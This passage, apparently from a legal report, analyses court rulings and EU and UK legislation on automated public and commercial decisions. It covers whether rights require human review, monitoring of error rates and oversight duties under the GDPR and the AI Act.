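- The authority must keep control of the algorithm and be able to explain in detail how it treated the person.

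The Council concluded from the duty to keep control that an authority may not make decisions solely with an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's "control and validation". Four years later, the Court of Justice used similar wording for air passenger screening. The French version is clearer because it permits a system that has learned from data so long as someone approves each change and can explain the results. This lends some support to the narrow reading of the Court of Justice's ruling.

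The Council upheld the French law partly because it provided for human review on request, but parliament had already written that safeguard into the law. For the same reason as in the air passenger case, it is uncertain whether the Council would have struck down the law without it.

### What the judgments have in common

| Case | System | Right | What was wrong | Outcome | Human review required as such? |
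|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | Fraud risk scores | Private life | Secret model, no independent prior review | Provisions not binding | No; the existing check was not enough |
| Hesse and Hamburg, Germany, 2023 | Police data analysis | Informational self-determination | Broad powers on weak grounds | One provision void, one kept temporarily | No; written reasons before a search, for the interim |
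| *Glukhin*, Strasbourg, 2023 | Facial recognition | Private life, expression | Few limits, use against peaceful protest | Damages | No |
| 2018-765 DC, France, 2018 | Administrative algorithms | Constitutional guarantees of rights | Nothing, given the safeguards | Law upheld | On request, under the law itself |
| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa, 2025 | Database and bank checks | Social security, equality | Bad data, no new evidence on appeal | Checks invalid; appeal pending | No |
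| T-323, Colombia, 2024 | Chatbot used by a judge | Due process | Nothing in this case | No violation; guidelines ordered | Yes, for judging |
| Houston teachers, US, 2017 | Performance scores | Due process | Scores nobody could check | Claim allowed to proceed, then settlement | No |
| MiDAS, US, 2019 and 2022 | Fraud findings | Due process | Alleged lack of notice and hearing | Claims allowed to proceed, then settlement | No |
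| *Loomis*, US, 2016 | Risk score at sentencing | Due process | Nothing, given the limits on its use | Sentence upheld | In effect, for sentencing |

Judges' demands depended largely on what the system did. When the state was searching for suspects, European judges wanted a law that limited the search and let outsiders check it. When people had lost an income or a job, South African and American judges wanted them to be able to see and answer the evidence. Only courts considering the work of judges insisted on a human decision-maker. The French parliament made much the same distinction in 1978.

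The French and Dutch rulings treat secrecy differently. French law bars an authority from deciding by algorithm alone if the algorithm is secret, which suggests that an official's involvement can make up for some secrecy. In The Hague, officials were involved, but the system still failed because of its secrecy. The Dutch view seems better for systems that look for suspects. An official who does not know why the model selected someone can add little, and the person selected cannot object to a report she has never heard of.

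For decisions made outside the courtroom, these judgments mostly fit the moderate claim that a right requires some adequate safeguard, which the legislature may choose. The Hague court left room for safeguards that compensate for secrecy, and the German court let the legislature accept weaker grounds for using a power if it made the power narrower. Under *Mathews*, judges compare the benefits and burdens of safeguards. The Colombian rule, by contrast, does not depend on how accurate the software is, so a better program would not satisfy it.

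These rulings may not show that rights never require a human decision-maker in administration. Judges mostly answer the questions the parties raise, and the South African claimants never asked for a human to decide each application. The Dutch claimants did argue that SyRI lacked meaningful human involvement, but the court could decide the case without ruling on that point.

The cases are also an unusual sample. Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, points out that litigation over SyRI produced a documentary record that most automated systems never generate, partly because those systems are opaque. Systems that reach a court tend to have an obvious fault, such as stale data or a secret formula, and judges can condemn the fault without deciding whether a person should have been in charge. Of these courts, only the French Council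 had to decide whether an accurate and open system may refuse someone a benefit with no human involved.

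## Do rights require a system's error rates to be monitored?

Most of the claimants in these cases could point to something that had happened to them, but some faults appear only when somebody counts many cases together. Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them, or 2,000 people, are committing fraud. The agency's software flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 1,600 people correctly and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest claimants wrongly, so about 75% of its flags are wrong.

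An official who reviews one flag can't see this, because her file would look the same if only 7% of the flags were wrong. If she clears the claimant, she corrects one mistake. Her colleagues in other offices do the same, and none of them has much reason to suspect the software. Appeals reveal little more. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged people appeals and they all win, the agency loses 490 appeals. Its managers may find that number reassuringly low in a scheme with 100,000 claimants.

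The 5% may also be an average of different error rates for different groups. Suppose the software wrongly flags 4% of the 73,500 honest claimants born in the country and 8% of the 24,500 born abroad. That makes 2,940 and 1,960 people, or 4,900 in all, as before. The software is twice as likely to flag an honest claimant born abroad, but she can't tell that from her file. Even a careful study of the wrong flags could mislead, since 60% of them concern people born in the country. To find the disparity, someone has to know how many honest people in each group the software examined, including those it never flagged, who have no reason to complain.

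### Seven years of appeals

Judges may be slow to notice a pattern even after many people have appealed. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, they took about seven years. The state paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked their claims later. If a parent could not prove some of her costs or her own contribution, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, in some cases about €30,000, and it could go back five years. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, reports that some parents won at first. The tax authority then appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which upheld this "all or nothing" approach until October 2019.

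When the Council of State changed its mind, it explained that the large number of similar cases had shown how severe the consequences were. In a sense, the appeals did serve as monitoring, but very slowly and to the detriment of the families who lost. The Venice Commission suspects that too little information about the scale of the problem reached the judges from the lower courts.

Other faults were harder to see from a single appeal. The tax authority had labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which prevented them from repaying in instalments. In 94% of these cases the label later turned out to be unjustified, for example because nobody had properly recorded a reason for it. The tax authority's self-learning risk model also used nationality, among many other indicators, to select claims for scrutiny. A parent who appealed would argue about receipts without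 knowing why her claim had been picked. In 2020, after investigating the system itself, the Dutch data protection authority reported on the use of nationality.

Better statistics might not have saved the parents. Anyone could see from a single file that reclaiming a year's allowance over a missing receipt was harsh, and some lower courts did. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blames the legislature for a rigid law and the administrative courts for helping to apply it more ruthlessly than it required. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a later inquiry found the Council of State kept approving the approach even after its disastrous consequences were known. A duty to count errors therefore achieves little unless someone is also required to act on the count. But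 error figures would have helped in 2017, when the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and the government thought it was an isolated case.

### From a right to a duty to measure

Neither the European Convention nor the EU Charter mentions error rates, so lawyers who want a duty to monitor them have to derive it from something more general. One possible source is the state's positive obligations, which require it to take reasonable steps against some violations that it knows about or ought to know about. An agency that runs software on 100,000 people ought to know that the software makes mistakes, and failing to count them should not allow it to plead ignorance.

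Council of Europe bodies have moved towards calling for monitoring in two texts from 2020, both listed in a background paper from the European Court of Human Rights. A recommendation asks states to keep algorithmic systems in line with human rights during their "ongoing deployment", and a resolution calls for periodic human rights impact assessments in policing and criminal justice. Neither text is binding, however, and courts usually let states choose how to fulfil a positive obligation.

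Equality rights give a more direct reason to collect figures for each group. Claimants usually prove indirect discrimination by comparing how a rule affects different groups. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), about the disproportionate number of Roma children in special schools, the Strasbourg court accepted statistics as initial evidence, so the state had to justify the difference. If people need statistics to prove a violation, a state that declines to collect them can make the right nearly unenforceable. But equality gives no reason to object to a system that wrongly flags members of every group equally often.

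Proportionality requires error rates to be monitored. An authority justifies an intrusion by its benefits, which depend on facts that can change. In HMRC's rollout, a much smaller share of the claimants proved ineligible than in the pilot. An authority that kept citing the pilot would be relying on results that no longer described the scheme. On this reasoning, the duty to measure lasts as long as the intrusion. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it told air passenger units to revise their criteria regularly.

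The right to an effective remedy also supports monitoring, because a remedy must work in practice. In the example, everyone who appealed won, but nine in ten of the people wrongly flagged never appealed. An agency that looked only at its appeals might conclude that its remedy worked perfectly. To discover the problem, it needs to know roughly how many people it has wrongly flagged. The same right is a reason to monitor the appeals as well as the software, including how long appeals take and who gives up.

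### A police force that had not looked

These derivations are plausible, but courts have rarely had to rule on them. Two leading judgments on testing for bias, one British and one Canadian, relied on statutes.

South Wales Police used cameras to scan faces in public places and software to compare them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this partly under the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. A lower court had rejected this claim partly because there was no evidence of bias. The appeal judges said that this "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking what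 they have not yet discovered. Calling the deployment a trial did not excuse the force, because a trial is a particularly good time to gather such information.

The lower court had also been impressed that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to decide to act on a match before anyone was stopped. The Court of Appeal replied that people misidentify faces too, and that this human check did not answer Bridges's complaint that the force had not informed itself about the software. The check therefore did not excuse the force from examining the software's results as a whole.

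The force did have some figures from a constable who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. White north Europeans made up 98% of the people correctly matched and 98.5% of those wrongly matched, so he saw no ethnic bias. But he had counted only people who set off an alert. Without knowing how many people of each ethnicity had passed the cameras, he could not tell whether the software misidentified some groups more often. He did find a difference between the sexes, since 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men, although two unusually generic faces accounted for a number of the false matches.

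The manufacturer said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but it kept the details secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this secrecy understandable, but held that it did not fulfil the force's own duty, which the force could not delegate. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcome the ruling for its guidance on whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm.

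The equality duty governs only how an authority decides, so a force that tested the software, found a modest bias and considered it honestly might still be allowed to use it. Parliament could also repeal the duty. Under Article 8 of the Convention, Bridges won on the officers' discretion but lost on proportionality. He wanted the judges to weigh the effect on everyone who had passed the cameras, but they answered that a negligible intrusion does not become weightier because many other people experience it too. That reasoning makes it harder to derive a duty to monitor error rates from proportionality, although losing a benefit is hardly a negligible intrusion.

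### A prisoner who could not prove the bias

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, objected to five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The scores influenced his security classification and decisions about parole. The developers had tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. When Ewert first complained in April 2000, the prison service admitted that it knew of no research validating them for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would obtain an independent opinion, but never did.

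In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Ewert won at the Supreme Court of Canada under a statute that requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. He did not have to prove that the service's assessment tools were inaccurate. It was enough that the service had known about doubts over the tools for years and could have done the research to address them. If it wanted to keep using the tools, it at least had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The majority added that the public also had an interest in this research, because an inaccurate tool might underestimate someone's risk. Two dissenting judges thought the statute only required the prison service to keep accurate records of the scores.

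All nine judges rejected his constitutional claims. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against arbitrary deprivations of liberty, but Ewert had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners was not rationally connected to predicting their risk. His expert could not say whether the bias was small and tolerable or much worse. The equality claim failed for a similar reason. Ewert had established a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated the danger those prisoners posed.

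Ewert needed research to prove a violation of his constitutional rights, but the prison service, which was best placed to do that research, had failed to do it for 18 years. The judges could have shifted the burden of proof, as the Court of Justice did in the Danish equal pay case, but they left it on him. The statute helped because it made the failure to check unlawful in itself. Hill and Wolfe, who represented an Indigenous legal organisation in the case, see a further advantage in relying on the statute, because its duties apply to everything the prison service does. But the ruling did not invalidate any of the decisions based on the scores, so Ewert would have to challenge each one separately.

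A European claimant might do better under the constitutional provisions themselves. Once she shows that an authority has interfered with her private life, the authority has to justify the interference, and it may struggle to do so if it doesn't know how often its system is wrong. An authority that doesn't monitor error rates therefore risks losing in court, though this falls short of a duty to monitor. The risk is uncertain because the Hague court did not make the Dutch state prove in advance that SyRI worked.

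### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act expressly requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, including many of those used for benefits, credit, recruitment and policing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 9 requires the provider, the body that develops a system or has it developed and markets it, to identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release.

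The deployer, the body that uses the system, has a lighter duty under Article 26(5). It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

| | AI Act | Argument from rights |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems | Any system that seriously affects a right, including a simple data match |
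| Who measures | Mainly the provider | The public authority that uses the system |
| What they measure | Performance and continued compliance with the Act | How often the system wrongs people, overall and by group |
| Who learns the result | The provider and, in some cases, regulators | Also courts and, at least in outline, the people affected |
| What follows | Correction or suspension | The same, and a second look at past decisions |

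A deployer could arguably comply with Article 26(5) without ever calculating group error rates if the system's instructions do not mention them. The judges in *Bridges* would not have accepted that from a police force. The Act also may not cover a data match like HMRC's, because it applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and HMRC's followed rules written by people. The 4,900 wrongly flagged claimants in the example would be affected in the same way whether or not the software counts as AI.

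The Act protects fundamental rights through the same kind of product certification that the EU uses for toys and lifts. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, warn that hardly anyone has experience of testing products against fundamental rights and that the methods are immature. A test can show whether a lift holds its stated load, but whether a system's flag wrongs someone depends partly on what the agency does next, which the provider may never see. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act rests on the unstated assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They doubt that this holds for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision.

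### How many errors are too many?

Judges have no obvious way to decide how often a system may be wrong, and critics can fairly ask what use a duty to monitor error rates would be without a limit on them. The courts have so far avoided the question. In *Ewert*, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to define what the prison service had to do beyond the research, because that would depend on the results. In *Bridges*, the judges refused to choose between experts who disagreed about the software.

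A court can use error rates without setting a maximum for them. Suppose the agency in the example adds an automatic check of payroll records, which clears nine in ten of the honest people flagged and none of the fraudulent ones. Wrong flags fall from 4,900 to 490, and their share of all flags falls from 75% to 23%. A judge who knows these figures and the cost of the check can decide whether the agency needed to suspend payments without it. A 75% share might be acceptable if a flag only triggered the check.

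The objection is stronger for differences between groups. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants have fraud rates of 1% and 4%, and software catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest people in each. The first group gets 80 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so 86% of its flags are wrong. The second gets 320 correct flags and 480 wrong ones, so 60% are wrong. Honest people are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, yet a flag is much less reliable in the first. To make the flags equally reliable, the agency would have to flag honest people in one group more often than in the other, or catch a smaller share of one group's fraud.

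A court that ordered equal error rates would have to specify which kind of error it meant, and equality law does not clearly answer that. It seems better for the legislature, or an agency accountable to it, to make the choice openly and for judges to review the reasons. Otherwise the software's designers make it, perhaps without noticing. A police force could still commission a test every year, file the results and change nothing, and a purely procedural duty would give a court few grounds to object.

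### Measuring what officials should not know

An agency can't compare error rates by ethnicity or religion unless someone knows people's ethnicity or religion, which privacy law tries to keep from officials. These aims conflicted in *Bridges*, where the police protected privacy by deleting the data of nearly everyone who passed the cameras almost immediately, which made it impossible to calculate error rates for each group. The Court of Appeal accepted that the rates couldn't be calculated, but held that the software might still be biased and needed testing. The force could have tested it on volunteers without keeping images of passers-by.

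Benefits agencies can't easily use volunteers, because their errors depend on real records. But a statistical office that doesn't decide claims could do the measuring. It could link samples of flagged and unflagged claims to survey answers about ethnicity, and give the agency only the totals. The Dutch affair is a good reason for this separation, since the tax authority used its data on nationality to select people for scrutiny. The Venice Commission also suggests preserving anonymised training data so that others can look for bias later. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

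Monitoring error rates does not work well for small groups. If a group has only 50 honest claimants, the difference between error rates of 4% and 8% is two people, which could easily be chance, and publishing the totals might reveal who they are. Pooling several years of data helps only if the system has stayed the same. For such groups, individual complaints may remain the best evidence that something is wrong.

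## Which oversight duties have legislators enacted, and may they withdraw them?

Bridges and Ewert both won under statutes, and CK's right to an explanation comes from the GDPR. The EU added more duties in the AI Act of 2024, but in 2025 and 2026 European legislators began to postpone some duties and loosen others. These changes help distinguish the duties that rights require from those that a majority once preferred, because a majority can lawfully withdraw only the duties that rights don't require.

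### The rule in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit is a legal effect, and a refused loan is usually significant enough. The article has three exceptions. An operator may decide by software alone if:

1. the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
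2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
3. the person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under all three, the decision may not be based on sensitive data, such as health data, unless the person explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it.

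Many disputes concern the word "solely". European data protection authorities issued guidelines on it in 2017, which Levitina (2024) summarises in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result, and the reviewer should also consider information other than the software's output. If an official routinely applies a computer's profile, the decision still counts as solely automated. Levitina criticises the GDPR for setting no standard for the quality of the reviewer's work, which the person affected cannot influence.

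### Who decides when one company scores and another acts?

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused credit to an applicant after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice saw that this argument would leave OQ with nobody to ask. The lender that had made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA denied having decided anything. The judges therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The Court of Justice left the German court to determine whether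 a national provision on scoring qualified.

It remains unclear how much reliance counts as "strong". If a lender turns down 99 of every 100 low scorers, the score plainly determines the outcome. If its staff read each file and lend to 30 of the 100, the score probably doesn't determine the outcome, though it still strongly affects an applicant's chances. A benefits office in an EU state that stopped payments on nearly every match it received from another department would be in much the same position as OQ's lender.

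### Uber's drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority applied the prohibition to Uber's decisions about its drivers and fined the company €824,990,000. The case began in 2020 with a complaint from the French Ligue des droits de l'Homme on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had, without any human involvement, temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn anything through the platform while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, according to Security Affairs' *When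 the Algorithm Fires You*.

Uber has said it will appeal. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that the company's policies include human reviews. Reviews after the deactivation would not address the main finding, since a driver who gets her account back after a week has still lost a week's income. If staff looked at the evidence beforehand, the question would be whether they could overrule the software and sometimes did. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in a 2023 case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, and thought the staff's role was hardly more than symbolic.

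The fine came six years after the complaint and does not compensate anyone. The GDPR entitles people to damages for violations, but drivers have to claim them separately.

For platform workers, the EU has gone further than Article 22. A directive adopted in 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It is one of the few EU rules that require a human decision-maker as such, and it covers companies as well as public authorities.

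### Five articles of the AI Act

Article 22 applies when no person takes a meaningful part in a decision. The AI Act regulates the system itself, so its duties apply even if an official makes the final decision. The table sets out the most relevant articles for high-risk systems, as adopted in 2024.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
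| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | No individual claim |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | No individual claim |
| 27 | Public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Assess before first use who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what to do if things go wrong | At most a published summary |
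| 85 | Market surveillance authority, the regulator for AI products | Take complaints into account in its work | A right to complain, but none to a ruling on her own case |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone, and the main elements of the decision | A clear and meaningful explanation |

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to enable people to intervene, "as appropriate and proportionate", but it generally does not require anyone to check each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national legislators may exempt the police and the border and asylum authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate, even though mistakes by these authorities can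 deprive people of their liberty.

Article 27 requires the deployer to assess several things a court would want to know in a proportionality case, including the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. The deployer must report the results to the regulator but does not need its approval to go ahead. The deployer also has no express duty to abandon a system that the assessment shows to be harmful.

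Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act, which cover complaints and explanations, give people less protection than they appear to. The GDPR lets a person take a data protection authority to court if it ignores her complaint for three months, but Article 85 contains no similar rule. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide one, and it does not entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision. If the explanation shows that the system used the wrong address, she needs another legal route to correct the result.

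### How a reviewer can cost people their rights

The legal scholar Claudio Sarra has identified a gap between the AI Act and the GDPR. If a bank uses a high-risk system to assess loan applications, Article 26(2) of the AI Act obliges it to assign somebody to oversee the system. The bank can then argue that a person took part in the decision, so it was not solely automated and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. If this argument succeeds, a rejected applicant loses the rights to human intervention, to put her case and to contest the decision, even if the overseer never seriously looked at her application. She gets the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act instead.

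Properly applied, the law should prevent the worst version of this. The AI Act's overseer may be only what Baum and Laux call a switch, someone who watches the system and can halt it. If the overseer does nothing while the software refuses an applicant, no person has taken part in the refusal. Under the 2017 guidelines, a reviewer who merely approves the software's output does not count as human involvement either. After *SCHUFA*, the score itself may count as the decision. The GDPR also makes the bank responsible for demonstrating that it complies.

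But the applicant has to know that there is something to dispute. Levitina warns that companies may read Article 22 narrowly, conclude that a human's presence takes them outside it, and tell people nothing about the software. Nobody outside the company could then detect a violation. The AI Act requires deployers to inform people that a high-risk system has helped decide about them, but the EU has delayed this duty, among others. Levitina proposes always telling people about the automated part of a decision and how much a human contributed. This modest change would remove the incentive to add a human reviewer just to avoid disclosure.

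A competent reviewer leaves a smaller gap in the applicant's protection. He may examine the file before the decision with the care that Article 22 otherwise guarantees only afterwards, but he usually does so without hearing from her. If her payslips are missing, he can't learn from the file what they would have shown. Review before the decision therefore can't replace the applicant's right to put her case, and it would make more sense for that right to depend on the decision's effect than on how much of the decision software made.

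### The delay and the proposed rewrite

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June the European Parliament approved a delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The stated reason was that companies first needed technical standards and other support. InfoCom reports that the legislation also allows operators to use personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias in systems that are not high-risk.

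The delay covers Articles 14, 26 and 27. Articles 85 and 86 are in a later part of the Act and seem to have applied since August 2026. But Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and if the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also delayed, a deployer could argue that it does not yet have to explain its decisions. Public authorities may have longer, because the 2024 text gave them until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

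Article 22 of the GDPR is under revision too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if it meets one of three conditions. These conditions are nearly the same as the existing exceptions, but the change could still matter because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might interpret the conditions of a permission more generously.

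The Commission also proposed changing the condition on contracts so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, Uber would struggle to argue that it needs software to deactivate a driver if its staff could do so. Under the proposal, the availability of staff would no longer count against that argument. Uber would still have to inform drivers and let them obtain human intervention, so the proposal would not legalise everything the Dutch authority found.

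In Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted in February, the data protection authorities strongly urged legislators to reject another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data. They criticized the new Article 22 more mildly. In its press release *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB, which brings the authorities together, placed the article among changes that need "fine-tuning" and asked for clarification to make it meaningful and legally sound.

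National governments then considered the proposal in the Council of the EU, which must agree on the law with the European Parliament. By March 2026, the Council appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22 from its draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again states that people have "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision unless an exception applies. It keeps the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. But its preamble still appears to accept the Commission's point about contracts, that a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it.

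The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but it is uncertain how far that position changes Article 22. The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the main amendments to the GDPR, and none concerns automated decisions. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the October position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no such amendment either. These omissions suggest that governments have rejected the permission the Commission wanted, but leave open whether they would widen the exception for contracts.

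Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. It largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February 2027, after which the two institutions can start negotiating. Until they agree on a new text, Article 22 applies as it stood in 2018.

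### A British permission and a European treaty

The UK has already made a change of the kind the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Companies and authorities may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, and the old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. For every significant automated decision, they must inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and lets ministers specify further what that means.

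Parliament thus dropped the general requirement that a human make the decision but kept human review on request. The British rule on review is clearer than the EU's, which does not expressly guarantee human intervention when a law authorises the automated decision. But the British safeguards might not have helped Simon Pilbrow, because HMRC maintains that its staff made the decision to suspend payments.

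The Council of Europe, the separate organisation behind the European Convention, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Signing the treaty commits a government to very little, because it binds only states and organisations that ratify it. It takes effect only after five have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe.

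Article 14 of the treaty requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. People must receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" such a system, and must have an effective way to complain to the authorities. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. Because Article 14 covers decisions that a system only "substantially informed", a state could not escape the duty by adding a reviewer, so the treaty avoids the gap between the two EU laws. But Article 14 applies only insofar as a state's international obligations already require a remedy, and neither article requires a human to decide or review anything. The treaty mostly applies existing rights to a new technology, so it is weak evidence that European states regard human review as a right of its own.

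### Constitutional minimum or policy choice?

Few would argue that the Charter requires Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act exactly as they stand. If it did, the EU would have been in breach since the Charter became binding in 2009, and would have prolonged the breach in 2026 by delaying the articles for sixteen months. But the delay does not by itself show that legislators are free to withdraw these duties, because legislatures do pass unconstitutional laws. In 2014, for example, the Court of Justice struck down an entire directive on the retention of telephone and internet data. Judges also sometimes allow time for an unconstitutional law to be repaired. German judges left the Hesse police provision in force for several months under interim conditions.

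A more useful test, as with HMRC's payroll check, is whether removing the duty would violate a right. France's Constitutional Council has long used a version of this test. Parliament may amend or repeal a law at any time, as long as it does not deprive constitutional requirements of legal guarantees. An optional safeguard can therefore become compulsory if no others remain.

If the EU repealed Article 22 of the GDPR, the general ban on solely automated decisions, without replacing it, some protections would survive because the Charter itself contains them. Article 8 of the Charter guarantees access to one's data, the correction of errors and control by an independent authority. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about data transfers to the United States, the Court of Justice held that legislation violates the essence of Article 47 if it gives people no legal means of seeing their data or having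 them corrected. The Charter's text contains no general ban on solely automated decisions, so a claimant would have to persuade a court that the remaining protections were inadequate.

The table applies the test to a public authority bound by the Charter. The classifications are a reading of the case law, and a court could disagree with several of them.

| Duty | Minimum or choice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
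| Access to one's data and correction of errors | Minimum | Article 8 of the Charter, and *Schrems* on the essence of Article 47 |
| A tribunal that can examine and reverse the decision | Minimum | Article 47 |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Minimum in substance, choice in form | People cannot use Article 47 without them |
| Individual review of hits from mass screening | Minimum on present case law | *La Quadrature du Net* derived it without a statute on human review |
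| A human decision in every significant case | Choice, unless no other safeguard is adequate | Notice, reasons and quick review may protect people as well |
| Human intervention by the authority on request | Choice if a quick independent review exists | A tribunal can supply the human judgment |
| Trained overseers and a system designed for oversight | Choice, but compulsory in substance if human review is what makes the system lawful | An incompetent reviewer cannot compensate for an unreliable system |
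| A formal impact assessment | Choice in form | The authority must still know enough to justify the intrusion |
| A complaint to the AI regulator | Choice | Courts and data protection authorities remain available |

By this standard, the British reform probably stays above the minimum for most decisions, since it keeps information, human intervention and a way to contest the result. A law that still permitted automated decisions but abolished the ways to contest them would very likely fall below it. If the EU has delayed Article 86 of the AI Act, the delay matters little to a benefit claimant whose national law already entitles her to reasons. It may matter a good deal to the loan applicant, because the bank does not owe her the reasons that a public authority would.

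The test's weakness is that it examines duties one at a time. For example, a parent in an EU state might have her benefit suspended in 2027 because of a software flag. Because an official signed the suspension, the office says Article 22 does not apply. The AI Act's oversight duties are on hold, or will never apply because the software follows rules that people wrote. She has access to her data and a right of appeal, but the appeal takes a year and her payments stay suspended until then. No single gap is clearly unlawful, yet together they may leave her without an effective remedy. A legislature can therefore fall below the minimum without repealing any duty that the minimum itself includes, and a court would have to examine all the protections that remain.

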